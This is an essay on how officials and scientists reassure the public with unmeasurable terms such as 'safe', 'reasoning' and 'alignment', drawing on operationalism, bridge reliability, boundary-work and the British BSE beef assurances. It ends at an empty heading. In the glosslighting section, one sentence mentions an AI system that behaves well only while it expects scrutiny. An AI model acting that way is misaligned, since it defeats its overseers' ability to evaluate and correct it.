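# When AI researchers reassure the public using concepts they cannot operationalize

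## What does it mean to reassure people with a concept that cannot be measured?

A reassurance is a public statement meant to lower people's concern about a danger. Governments, companies and scientists make them about food, medicines, earthquakes and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). They usually use ordinary words such as "safe" or "under control". British officials told shoppers that beef was safe during the mad cow disease (BSE) epidemic, and an Italian official called the small tremors at L'Aquila a "discharge of energy" shortly before the 2009 earthquake. AI researchers have told the public that their programs do not really understand anything, and AI companies have described their models as safe.

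Reassurances that rely on a concept nobody can measure may well be true, and people who face a danger often want and need them. But listeners often cannot tell what the speaker is ruling out. To operationalize a concept is to say which observations or measurements would show that it does or does not apply. If an official calls a food safe without specifying these, people who keep eating it have no agreed way to tell if the official was wrong.

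### Operational definitions and proxies

The demand that concepts be defined by operations goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist whose laboratory produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), this experience and Einstein's theory of relativity both influenced the doctrine he set out in 1927 in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

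Bridgman's main example was length. We can measure a table with a ruler. To find the distance to the Moon, astronomers time a beam of light there and back. Light would take too long to return from a distant star, so they need a much longer chain of inference. Bridgman held that these procedures strictly define different concepts, which may share a name only as long as the procedures agree wherever their ranges overlap. He worried that people habitually use a familiar word in new settings without noticing that the familiar way of checking it no longer works.

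W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who worked on industrial quality, applied the idea to commerce and government. He called an operational definition "a procedure agreed upon for translation of a concept into measurement" (quoted by the Deming Institute). In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), he asked what "50 per cent wool" means on a blanket's label. Does it mean half by weight, and if so, at what humidity? Can the bottom half be wool and the top half something else? To settle this, a buyer and a seller must agree on how many pieces to cut from the blanket, where to cut them and how much the pieces may differ. Deming thought that "safe", "reliable" and "polluted" likewise mean something in business or government only once someone has defined them in statistical terms.

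When people can't directly measure what they care about, they often measure a proxy that stands in for it. Psychologists who studied hunger in rats used the time since the last feeding, which is convenient, but a rat that has spent that time running needs food more than one that has slept. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses hunger as an example to explain construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept its users say it measures.

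No single result establishes construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores rise with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation alone does not show that the test measures proneness to anxiety. A researcher also needs to find that the scores go with friends' ratings of tenseness, and that patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher than other people. It also helps if the scores do not go with social class or career aims, because then the test probably isn't picking up academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl also described a real measure that failed. Researchers had measured "empathy" by asking a judge to watch someone briefly and predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge tended to see people in general, so a high score was no evidence of insight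 into anyone in particular. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers do the checking Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is still unknown.

### Two ways to describe a bridge

Suppose an official says that a bridge is safe, while an engineer says that it can carry lorries of up to 40 tonnes, with about a one-in-a-million chance of failure in any year.

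The philosopher Karl Popper took the content of a statement to be the set of observations that would refute it, so a statement that rules out more tells the listener more. The official seems to have ruled out a collapse. Yet if the bridge fell next week, the official could answer that the flood was exceptional, that the lorry was overloaded, or that nobody had promised zero risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write product standards, would even support the last answer. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context under society's current values. The guide notes that the public often takes "safe" to mean protection from all hazards. It recommends avoiding the word where it adds nothing, for instance by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

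The engineer's figure comes out of a calculation that other engineers can repeat. As de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars show in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts* (2023), it starts from a difference:

Z = R − (m_G × G + m_T × T)

Here R is the strength of the bridge, G is its own weight, T is the heaviest traffic load in the period, and the two factors m allow for errors in the model. Nobody knows any of these exactly, so the engineer gives each a probability distribution. The chance of failure, P, is the chance that Z is zero or below. The Eurocode, the European standard for structural design, expresses this as a reliability index β, with P = Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the middle of its three classes of structure, it recommends an index of at least 4.7 for a single year, or a chance of failure of about 1.3 in a million.

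A listener, or someone acting for the listener, can challenge this claim in several ways. If a girder gives way under a 40-tonne lorry, the engineer has to explain why. An inspector can test the concrete and weigh the traffic to check the assumed distributions. The probability of failure is harder to check, because one collapse does not disprove a small probability, but collapse records from many bridges can. Among 100,000 bridges that each have a 1.3 in a million chance of collapsing in a year, one collapse every seven or eight years would be normal, and ten in one year would discredit the figure. Proske (2019), in *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges*, compared recorded collapses with the probabilities that engineers had calculated.

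The word "safe" also hides a disagreement that is visible in the numbers. For existing structures of the same class, the Dutch standard sets a minimum reliability index of 3.4 for one year, based on human safety alone. That corresponds to a chance of failure of about one in 3,000, some 260 times the Eurocode figure for a new structure. The gap has decent reasons, chiefly the cost of strengthening or replacing an old bridge that still has useful years in it. But a driver who hears that an old bridge and a new one are both safe would not guess that the limits differ by so much.

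An engineer who says a bridge can carry 40 tonnes has promised nothing about ships. In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed and six construction workers died. A year later the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (2025), found that the bridge's risk of collapse from a ship strike had been almost 30 times the accepted threshold for critical bridges. That threshold is 0.0001 a year, so the Key Bridge's risk was nearly 0.3 per cent a year. The association of US state highway officials had published a method for calculating this risk in 1991 and urged owners of existing bridges to use it. It repeated that advice in 2009. The Key Bridge's owner never made the calculation. More generally, Proske found that accidental loads, including floods, are the main cause of bridge collapses. The 40-tonne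 figure is therefore itself only a proxy for a bridge's safety, and for some bridges a poor one.

### Four cases that are easy to confuse

When a reassurance turns out badly, or just sounds hollow, critics tend to call it a lie, while the people who gave it tend to call it a misunderstanding. At least four different things may have happened.

| Case | What has happened | With the bridge |
|---|---|---|
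| Missing criterion | Nobody, the speaker included, can say what observation would settle the matter | An official says "safe" and has no test in mind |
| Mismatched criterion | The speaker has a criterion, but the audience assumes another | An engineer means "below one in 3,000 a year"; drivers hear "it will not fall" |
| Substituted proxy | The speaker measured one thing and claimed another | The bridge passed a load test, so the owner calls it safe, floods and ships included |
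| False claim | The concept is measurable and the claim about it is wrong | The owner says 40 tonnes; the bridge can bear 25 |

A criterion may be missing because the speaker was careless, but sometimes a whole field lacks one. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind cites a collection of some 70 definitions of "intelligence" and finds no agreed criteria for "understanding" either. Other concepts can be tested in only one direction. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a successful attack shows that a computer system is insecure, while no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Much talk about danger has the same asymmetry, so a long quiet period is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

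With a mismatched criterion, the speaker may be sincere and, by their own definition, correct. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" for open assault on others while the other includes repressed hostility. The same evidence convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. More data will not settle their disagreement, but explaining what each of them means might, so the mismatch is the easiest of the four to repair if the speaker wants to.

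Substituted proxies are harder to spot because the speaker has real evidence. Nguyen describes image classifiers that scored well partly by learning the background, so they recognised cows much better on grass than on a beach. Deming received a letter from a large airline promising that nine new aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before they entered service. He asked how past tests could cover all future conditions. He wrote that no statistical method can extend a result beyond the range of conditions tested, whether to other patients, higher voltages or longer use of a drug. Only knowledge of the subject can do that. A speaker who goes from "it passed our tests" to "it is safe" is relying on such knowledge and should be able to say what it is.

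A false claim is the most familiar of the four, and in one respect the best, because the speaker has to commit to something definite. A speaker can make a false claim without lying. If the owner of the Key Bridge had told drivers in 2023 that the risk from ships was within the accepted threshold, the statement would have been false, but the owner would not have known it.

A reassurance can also shift from one case to another under questioning. A speaker may say "safe" with nothing definite in mind and then, when a journalist presses, cite whatever test results are at hand, which turns a missing criterion into a substituted proxy.

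### The objection from science

By the middle of the twentieth century, most philosophers had rejected Bridgman's doctrine, for reasons that apply directly to demands that public speakers define their terms. If a concept means only the procedure used to measure it, nobody can ask whether that procedure measures the concept well, which is the question of construct validity. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, objected that defining a separate concept for every procedure would leave physics with countless lengths and temperatures and prevent it from giving a unified account of nature. When Bridgman complained that general relativity was too far removed from what could be measured, Einstein replied that a physical theory does not need a separate operational test for each of its assertions.

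According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman admitted that his famous sentence, taken out of context, was "obviously going too far". He had also recognised from the start that some legitimate concepts connect with measurement only indirectly. One of his examples was the stress inside a solid body, which bridge engineers calculate.

People spoke of hot and cold long before thermometers existed, judging only by touch. Cronbach and Meehl used temperature to show how a vague concept can lead to a better test than the one it started with. People accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. It then proved steadier than touch, and a theory of molecular motion later explained why. Had scientists refused to discuss heat until they could define it, they would never have built the thermometer. Similarly, a claim that something is safe is not false or meaningless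 just because the speaker cannot operationalize "safe".

I think the objection succeeds against Bridgman's theory of meaning, but it leaves a smaller demand standing.

A reassurance changes what listeners do. People who accept one eat the beef or go back to bed, and they stop looking for signs of trouble, as the speaker intended. If the reassurance is wrong, they may find out only when they are harmed. Physicists who accept a concept without a direct test keep probing the theory around it, and little happens to anyone if they take decades to find a fault.

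Even critics of operationalism accepted that concepts need some testing. Cronbach and Meehl allowed concepts far removed from observation, provided the surrounding theory connects to observation somewhere and its users show "explicit, public steps of inference". On their account, a researcher whose predictions keep failing cannot go on claiming that the test works. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that psychologists who offered operational definitions were only partially and provisionally specifying how they used their terms. In his lectures, the statistician Walter Shewhart kept to a milder rule than Bridgman's, that a statement nobody can test has no practical value. This rule leaves open whether the statement is true.

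People can check a reassurance if the speaker states in advance what would count as its failure. A partial and provisional criterion is enough, and it need not include a probability. A bridge owner who says "We will close the bridge if this crack grows by two millimetres" gives drivers less information than the engineer's calculation contains, but tells them what to watch and commits to acting on it. Software engineers already hold one another to a similar standard. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* requires that people be able to evaluate whether a claim about a system is true, and that an argument link the claim to objective evidence.

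Even asking speakers only to name a test has a drawback, because they may name whichever one is easy to run. The public then gets a proxy instead of an honestly vague claim. Where no good test exists, it is better to say so and offer the reassurance as a personal judgement. Deming was blunt about the worth of such judgements, writing that an estimate from a sample an expert has picked by judgement is worth no more than the reputation of the person who signs the report.

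## Why do scientists speak to the public in terms they have not defined?

Listeners who cannot check a reassurance have to judge it by who gives it. When the speaker is a scientist, they usually rely on the reputation of science. Sociologists have studied how scientists build and protect that reputation, and their work partly explains why scientists leave the terms they use in public loosely defined.

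Scientists also often leave terms undefined simply because nobody defines most of the words they use. A scientist with two minutes on the radio says "safe" because the presenter asked about safety. It is more puzzling when scientists leave a term undefined for years after learning that the public understands it differently.

### Gieryn's boundary-work

Philosophers long looked for a trait that separates science from everything else. Auguste Comte thought only science used reasoning and observation to find laws. Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed to the norms of the scientific community, such as organized scepticism. By the early 1980s many scholars thought the search had failed, because each proposed trait also appeared outside science or was missing from much of what scientists do.

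People distinguish science from non-science every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but does not fund psychics. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how scientists make this distinction in practice and what they gain from it. He used the term "boundary-work" for the way they publicly attribute selected characteristics to science to set it apart from what they call non-science.

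His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. Jobs and money for scientists were scarce, and the clergy and engineers both stood in the way of more. The clergy still claimed authority over nature, and when cattle plague struck in 1865 and cholera in 1866, the response included national days of prayer. Tyndall encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for one hospital and then compare its death rates before and after, but nobody ran it. Engineers were an obstacle because many Britons believed that self-taught craftsmen had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without scientists, and so questioned why they should pay for science.

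Tyndall described science differently depending on which group he was contrasting it with.

| | Science against religion | Science against mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Observed facts, which check every theory | Theory about unseen causes behind the facts |
| Value | Practical usefulness | Culture and mental discipline, like reading Homer |
| What the rival lacks | Doubt and objectivity | Systematic experiment and indifference to profit |

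He had a practical reason to praise science as culture. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists could pay for research because they would profit from it. If science also trained the mind, the government had a reason to fund it and Oxford and Cambridge had a reason to teach it.

Gieryn's second case comes from Edinburgh in the early 1800s. Phrenologists held that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain and that a bigger organ means a stronger faculty, so they read character from bumps on the skull. George Combe, their most vocal Scottish advocate, said that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton measured it and found the opposite. Combe replied that Hamilton's measurements were irrelevant because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Another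 critic, Francis Jeffrey, complained that phrenologists' equivocations often let their theory "escape from direct refutation".

The critics had a point, but the anatomists who shut phrenology out of science also had professional interests to protect. Combe threatened the standing of experts by telling audiences to look at nature and judge for themselves. He also offered scientific answers to religious questions when most scientists wanted peace with the Church. He failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. A demand for definite terms can evidently be right even when it also serves the professional interests of those making it.

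By 1982 American scientists had plenty of public money and wanted to keep the government from controlling how they used it. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that Soviet weapons designers were benefiting from open American research. That August the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers scheduled for an optics meeting in San Diego. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences answered that universities produce basic knowledge, not instructions for building hardware, and that scientific communication accounted for very little of the technology the Soviets had acquired. The panel blamed espionage, illegal trade and legal purchases of equipment. In the same report, the panel wrote that American technological leadership rested on science and hinted that federal funding was too low.

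Gieryn points out that both claims can be true, because basic knowledge turns into products with time. But the panel drew a sharp line between basic and applied research when discussing secrecy, then blurred it when discussing money. This is the closest of his three cases to a reassurance, since scientists were telling a worried government that the danger lay elsewhere. They may well have been right. Gieryn left the public and its legislators to debate whether the advice served national security.

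Gieryn explained the pattern by joining two older theories of ideology, one that traces it to strains, meaning the conflicting demands that people in a role have to live with, and one that treats it as a weapon for a group's interests. Science really is both theoretical and empirical, both pure and useful, so scientists can choose among several true descriptions of it, and their interests guide which one they present. That is why he insisted that no one could accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the panel of bad faith.

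Tyndall could not have made half his arguments if he had committed himself to one definition of science. Words like "safe" and "intelligent" may stay undefined for the same reason, though Gieryn studied how scientists describe science, not how they describe dangers.

### Deciding who may define "harm"

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of law and science policy, applied the study of boundaries to regulators, who have to turn loosely defined terms into rules. Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, contrasted the science regulators use with ordinary research. Regulators work to legal deadlines, often from unpublished studies, and answer to Congress and the courts. Experts disagree more about what counts as a good study, and the answer has far greater financial and political consequences. The most contested questions, she wrote, lie in "a grey zone between science and policy".

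Whether such a question is called science or policy determines whether scientists or officials get to answer it. In disputes over substances that might cause cancer, Jasanoff found that scientists, public officials and political interest groups all used such labels to claim the right to interpret the evidence.

In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was revising its limit for ozone in the air and had to decide what counted as an "adverse health effect". Medicine can describe a passing cough, but somebody also has to decide whether people should put up with it. The agency's official science advisers criticized its reasoning. The EPA then turned to a friendlier committee and argued that the meaning of the phrase was a policy matter, which its official advisers did not need to review. This led to a lawsuit and much criticism. In the next review the EPA let the official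 advisers discuss the definition, and they eventually backed its approach to assessing risk. Jasanoff partly credits the less adversarial procedure, but also notes that the EPA had improved its methods in the meantime.

In another of her cases, experts made clear what they meant by "safe" and whom the word covered. Doctors had reported allergic reactions, some of them fatal, to sulfites, which keep food from discolouring. A panel working for the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that permitted doses were safe for the general population but carried a risk of "unpredictable severity" for especially sensitive people. It first proposed warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, industry and scientists, it decided that labels would not protect sensitive people everywhere and recommended banning sulfites in some foods, including fresh produce on salad bars. The agency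 followed this advice and met no serious opposition. At least in this case, being specific did not weaken the experts' authority.

### Admitting uncertainty without losing authority

Scientists who advise governments often have to admit that they are unsure. In *Representing Uncertainty in Global Climate Change Science and Policy*, Shackley and Wynne (1996) examined how climate scientists talked about uncertainty in their simulations. They argued that the way scientists discussed it helped them work with policymakers and affected how much authority the science seemed to have. Many of the scientists had to discuss uncertainty but did not want to imply it was a serious obstacle to using their results.

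Shackley and Wynne called the ways of speaking that reconcile the two "boundary-ordering devices". These work only if people on both sides of a boundary share a general interpretation while each side also has its own. Suppose a climate modeller says that more research will reduce the uncertainty. Other modellers may take this as an argument for modelling clouds better, while a minister may expect a firm answer before the next treaty. Both are satisfied, although nobody has said when or by how much the uncertainty will fall.

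Numbers can work the same way. A gas's global warming potential compares its warming effect with that of carbon dioxide over a set period. Shackley and Wynne (1997), in *Global Warming Potentials*, argued that ambiguity about the figure's exact meaning is a major reason why scientists developed it and why it has lasted as a policy tool. So people can agree on how to calculate a number without agreeing on what it means.

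### The case for loose terms

Not all of this looseness is a defect. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted a record of California's vanishing wildlife. Amateur collectors liked camping and conservation, trappers wanted money, and the university wanted prestige without having to pay for it. The museum flourished even though these people never agreed on its purpose.

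Star and Griesemer explain this partly through boundary objects, which are things or ideas flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognize. They describe four types. A repository, such as a library or a museum collection, lets people take what they need without agreeing on a purpose. An ideal type, such as the concept of a species, fits no single specimen exactly and is useful because it is fairly vague. Coincident boundaries are shared outlines with different contents. For example, amateurs and biologists used the same outline of California, but amateurs mapped campsites and trails while biologists mapped ecological zones. Standardized forms let scattered collectors record the same kinds of facts about each catch.

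Climate policy has similar examples. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* includes the 2 °C and 1.5 °C warming targets among the concepts that have brought climate scientists and policymakers together.

In Berkeley, Grinnell combined loose concepts with strict rules for labelling specimens and keeping field notes, down to the place and time of capture. Amateurs did not need a theory of species, but they had to follow these rules. Star later complained, in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, that many users of the boundary object idea had kept only its flexible meaning. The original account also covered the needs of the people doing the work and how they moved back and forth between loose and precise versions of the object. It is therefore only a limited defence of vague reassurance, because a public that hears "safe" and has no precise version to turn to is not in the position of Grinnell's collectors.

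### Glosslighting

The most recent account, *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026), deals with AI directly. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. Ordinary polysemy is harmless and unavoidable, but LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni call polysemy strategic when the speaker gains from the word's multiple meanings. In one version, which they call glosslighting, speakers use an everyday word in a narrow technical sense, so that it evokes the everyday meaning while the speakers can fall back on the technical one.

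They use "reasoning" as one of their examples. Jason Wei and colleagues found that language models solve more problems if prompted to write out intermediate steps, a method they called chain-of-thought prompting. In the text they left open whether the model was actually reasoning. In the title they wrote that the method "elicits reasoning". Later technical reports, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1, presented the method as a source of better reasoning capabilities. From there the mechanism works like this:

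1. Researchers pick a familiar word instead of coining a new one, and give it a narrow meaning.
2. The word travels into press releases, headlines and policy papers, mostly without the definition.
3. Readers supply the everyday meaning and conclude that the machine thinks as people do.
4. The researchers and their employers gain attention and funding from that impression.
5. If a critic objects, they can reply that "reasoning" only means intermediate text, and then go on using the word.

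LaCroix and colleagues treat "alignment" in the same way. In this report, the word means the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals and respects the limits its developers or users intend. They write that in public debate it suggests moral harmony between machines and human values. In the laboratory, researchers usually work with a proxy, such as a reward model trained on people's preferences. This gap lets developers hint at an ethical guarantee while committing only to a technical result. LaCroix and colleagues also recall that programmers used to call unintended behaviour a bug.

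The old word has problems too. A programmer can fix a bug in a line of code, but a trained network may acquire an unwanted tendency that no line of code contains, so a new term may mark a real difference. LaCroix and colleagues suggest describing alignment as how closely a model's outputs match the preferences of its developers or users. This is clearer, but a system that behaved well only while it expected scrutiny would count as aligned until its outputs changed. Such behavior is one of the failures alignment researchers most want to rule out.

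Glosslighting does not require an intent to deceive. LaCroix and colleagues call it "strategic" because its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward them, even if each speaker sincerely means the technical sense. They compare it with political code words that people pick up and repeat without knowing their history. A graduate student who writes "reasoning" because everyone else does may be glosslighting without realizing it. LaCroix and colleagues still hold researchers collectively responsible, because the misreading is predictable and researchers could choose other words. In their view, scare quotes and footnotes do not remove that responsibility.

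LaCroix and colleagues have trouble meeting this standard in their own vocabulary. Most readers will take "strategic" to mean deliberate, and "glosslighting" is meant to echo "gaslighting", which most people understand as malicious. They explain that gaslighting need not be intentional, but only in a footnote. This lapse does not refute their argument and may even support it, since it suggests that even careful writers easily slip into the habit. They also analyse words and headlines without testing what readers took "alignment" or "reasoning" to mean.

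### Telling boundary-work from honest looseness

Explanations based on interests are hard to refute because almost any statement serves somebody's interest. Tyndall benefited both from calling science useful and from calling it above mere usefulness. Gieryn picked disputes in which scientists clearly stood to gain professionally, and did not compare them with occasions when scientists stuck to a description that lost them money or standing. If such occasions are common, interests explain less than his cases suggest.

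A loose term may just be an honest simplification. One test is whether listeners would act differently if they learned the technical meaning. A doctor who calls the heart a pump leaves out a great deal, but a patient who later studies cardiology will not feel cheated. A driver might well feel cheated on learning how much riskier a "safe" old bridge may be than a new one. We can use this test to identify misleading terms, but not to explain why people used them.

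The term may also stand for a concept that scientists are still working out, as temperature once was. LaCroix and colleagues accept that sciences normally begin with everyday words and sharpen them, but object to people who exploit the old and new meanings at the same time. The history of the word can help distinguish the two. Scientists who are working out a concept tend to narrow it, and they give something up when a prediction fails. Combe instead loosened his standard of measurement after Hamilton's results went against him. It also matters whether speakers volunteer the narrow meaning or give it only when challenged.

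If scientists are doing boundary-work, the meaning they give a term should change with the audience and the aim while the evidence stays the same. A researcher could check this by collecting what the same scientists told funders, journalists and regulators in the same year, and asking readers who do not know the audience to judge which sense each statement used. The researcher could start with statements by the AI researchers on a 2009 panel about long-term fears of AI. Interests would be the better explanation if the broad meaning appeared mostly in requests for money and the narrow one mostly in answers about harm. If the meaning depended mainly on how much space the speaker had, simplification would be the better explanation. Neither Gieryn nor LaCroix and colleagues made this comparison.

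The three explanations can also be true at once. On Gieryn's account, a scientist whose concept is unfinished and who has two minutes of airtime can sincerely choose the true description that suits the profession.

### Do people who warn of danger do the same?

Scientists speak to the public in terms they have not defined at least some of the time. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus about what the field of AI safety covers. Many researchers would accept that it includes any work aimed at reducing harm from AI, but some of those most worried about catastrophe use the term mainly for catastrophic risks from future systems, which marginalizes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Both meanings can appear together, as in the Wikipedia article they cite, which first defines the field by harmful consequences in general and then describes it as particularly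 concerned with existential risks.

This looks a lot like Gieryn's boundary-work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that where people draw a field's boundaries affects which projects get priority and which experts governments consult, though they do not accuse anyone of drawing them to influence those decisions.

LaCroix and colleagues likewise say that glosslighting feeds panic as well as hype, for instance in talk of superintelligence. They claim that the end goal in both cases is to generate hype for the accumulation of capital. This claim about purpose is hard to reconcile with their point that glosslighting requires no intent. It also fits poorly with people who warn against building a technology at all.

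A warning that includes figures can still be unsound. In the 1980s the EPA's pesticide office judged that Alar, a plant growth regulator, posed a significant cancer risk. A panel of outside scientists found all the animal studies flawed, so the agency asked the manufacturer for more tests, which apparently confirmed the danger. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then published its own risk assessment, based partly on studies the panel had rejected. According to Jasanoff, the public gave it more weight than the official one because the group seemed more impartial. The manufacturer withdrew Alar under consumer pressure.

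Boundary-work and glosslighting therefore help explain why terms stay loose, but not why a speaker chooses to reassure people rather than alarm them. People keep looking for trouble after a vague warning, whereas a vague reassurance encourages them to stop. But someone who warns of a catastrophe without saying what would count against the warning can say every year that it hasn't happened yet, much as the official in the bridge example can explain away a collapse.

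## What did British officials mean when they said beef was safe?

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new cattle disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). It leaves tiny holes in a cow's brain, makes the animal nervous and unsteady, and always kills it. For most of the next ten years, officials told the public that British beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught the disease from cattle.

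The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips with June Bridgeman and the pathologist Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, asked the officials to explain their statements. Two had served as chief medical officer, the government's most senior medical adviser. When they told the country that beef was safe, they did not mean that it carried no risk.

### A "remote" risk

Cattle caught BSE from feed containing meat and bone meal, a protein supplement made from the remains of other animals. The government banned this feed for cattle and sheep in July 1988. It was much harder to find out whether people could catch BSE from beef, so scientists reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease British sheep had carried for more than 200 years without any known harm to the people who ate them. If BSE behaved like scrapie, beef was probably harmless too.

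In 1988 the government asked a small working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to assess the danger. Its report, published in February 1989, called the risk to people remote. It added that if this judgement was wrong "the implications would be extremely serious", and that complete reassurance might take a decade or more.

Over the following years officials often quoted the judgement but seldom repeated the warning. The Phillips inquiry found that they treated a provisional opinion, based on very little evidence, as an established scientific finding. The working party had made this easier by not putting a figure on "remote" or saying what discovery would change its mind. It also wanted manufacturers to keep certain cattle offal out of baby food, but did not ask for the same protection for adults.

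John MacGregor, the agriculture minister, went further than the working party. In June 1989 he announced a ban on cattle brain, spinal cord, spleen, thymus, tonsils and intestines in human food. These were the parts most likely to carry the infection. The ban took effect in England and Wales that November and became the public's main protection against BSE. According to the inquiry, though, the government played down the ban's importance to health when presenting it.

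### "Safely" or "with confidence"

In May 1990 vets announced that a cat in Bristol had died of a disease like BSE. Nobody had ever known a cat to catch scrapie, so the case weakened the comparison with scrapie that had been used to call the risk "remote". Some local authorities took beef off school menus. John Gummer, who had succeeded MacGregor, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the press.

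Sir Donald Acheson, chief medical officer from 1983 to 1991, then announced that everyone could eat British beef safely. Eight years later he told the inquiry that he had wanted to wait one day for a meeting of the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), the government's panel of experts on BSE and similar diseases. He was overruled because the government wanted a statement immediately (Connor, 1998, *Medical chief 'forced to say beef was safe'*).

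The day before, Acheson had agreed to say that people could eat beef "with confidence". He told the inquiry he could not reconstruct why he had followed the agriculture ministry and said "safely" instead. "With confidence" would have expressed a doctor's judgement, which listeners know can be wrong, whereas "safely" was a claim about the beef itself that nobody knew enough to make in May 1990. Acheson later thought he should have included "an element of uncertainty due to incomplete knowledge".

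He had resisted similar pressure over eggs. A junior minister pressed him hard for a less qualified statement that eggs were safe, and he refused because infected eggs were causing several thousand cases of food poisoning a year and some deaths. With beef he had only a dead cat and a doubtful comparison with sheep, so he had much weaker grounds for resisting a ministry that wanted a simple statement.

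### A risk acceptable to whom?

Acheson also said that only several years later did he become aware that for some people "safe", without qualification, means zero risk.

His successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, repeated the assurance in March 1993, after the press reported that a dairy farmer had died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare, fatal human disease in the same family as BSE. FWi's *Safe beef 'did not mean zero risk'* (1998), a farming news report, says Calman told the inquiry that he had meant the risk was negligible but not zero. He said "safe" meant "free from unacceptable risk or harm", and that calling a driver safe does not mean the driver will never have an accident.

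This is a respectable definition, almost the same as the one in the ISO/IEC guide on product standards. But passengers know roughly what a safe driver is. They have a fair idea of how often careful people crash, and they can ask about this driver's record or take the bus instead. Shoppers in 1993 had no record to consult. Calman had not told them what level of risk he found acceptable, and nobody had asked whether they accepted it.

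Officials could have fixed the mismatch in 1990 or 1993 by adding one sentence explaining that "safe" did not mean "without risk". That would also have led people to ask how large the risk was, which nobody could answer.

### What inspectors found in 1995

Calman told the inquiry that the assurances about beef's safety rested on the assumption that slaughterhouses were properly removing the brain, spinal cord and other banned offal.

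Officials had reason to doubt that the rules about BSE worked in practice. Cattle born after the 1988 feed ban kept developing the disease, eventually more than 40,000 of them, mostly because feed mills had contaminated cattle feed with feed meant for pigs and poultry. In 1995, government vets began making unannounced visits to slaughterhouses and found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that meat inspectors had passed as fit for people to eat. Even a scrap might matter a great deal, since experiments showed that a cow could catch BSE by eating a single gram of infected brain.

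Processors also used machines to strip leftover meat from cattle bones, and the rules allowed them to include the backbone until the government banned this in December 1995. They sold the resulting paste for cheap burgers and sausages, and it could contain any spinal cord that a slaughterman had missed.

According to FWi, the breaches shocked Calman. He clashed with agriculture officials over the wording of a public statement about the breaches, and they overruled him. In written evidence he accused Keith Meldrum, the chief veterinary officer, of "understating" how serious the findings were, though when he appeared before the inquiry he said he had not intended to criticize Meldrum personally.

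The reassurances continued in December 1995, when the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk". SEAC's chairman, John Pattison, wrote in a letter for a newspaper that the committee had "a high degree of confidence" in the safety of beef in the shops because of the measures it had recommended. His wording was better than Acheson's because it presented the claim as a judgement and gave a reason. But *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003), a commentary on the inquiry, agrees with Phillips that an advisory committee should advise the government and not appear to support the beef market.

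As late as that December, Calman endorsed newspaper advertisements by the Meat and Livestock Commission, which promoted British meat. He later told the inquiry that he had seriously doubted at the time whether the agriculture ministry's measures were keeping infected material out of food.

If "safe" means free from unacceptable risk, as Calman defined it, and nobody has said how much risk is unacceptable, an official can learn that the main safeguard is being breached and still sincerely call the food safe. A stated limit would have forced Calman to ask whether the breaches had raised the risk from beef above it.

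The reassurance may also have weakened the safeguard. Removing every piece of spinal cord is slow, unpleasant work, and slaughterhouse staff had been assured that BSE did not threaten people. Nick Brown, agriculture minister when the BSE Inquiry report came out, repeated its finding that the government had not communicated the possible risk to humans to the public, or to the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions (Brown, 2000, *Statement by the Rt Hon Nick Brown at the BSE Inquiry Report*). Calman similarly said that the farming and slaughterhouse industries "didn't quite realise just how serious this would be".

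### Why "no evidence" could not reassure anyone

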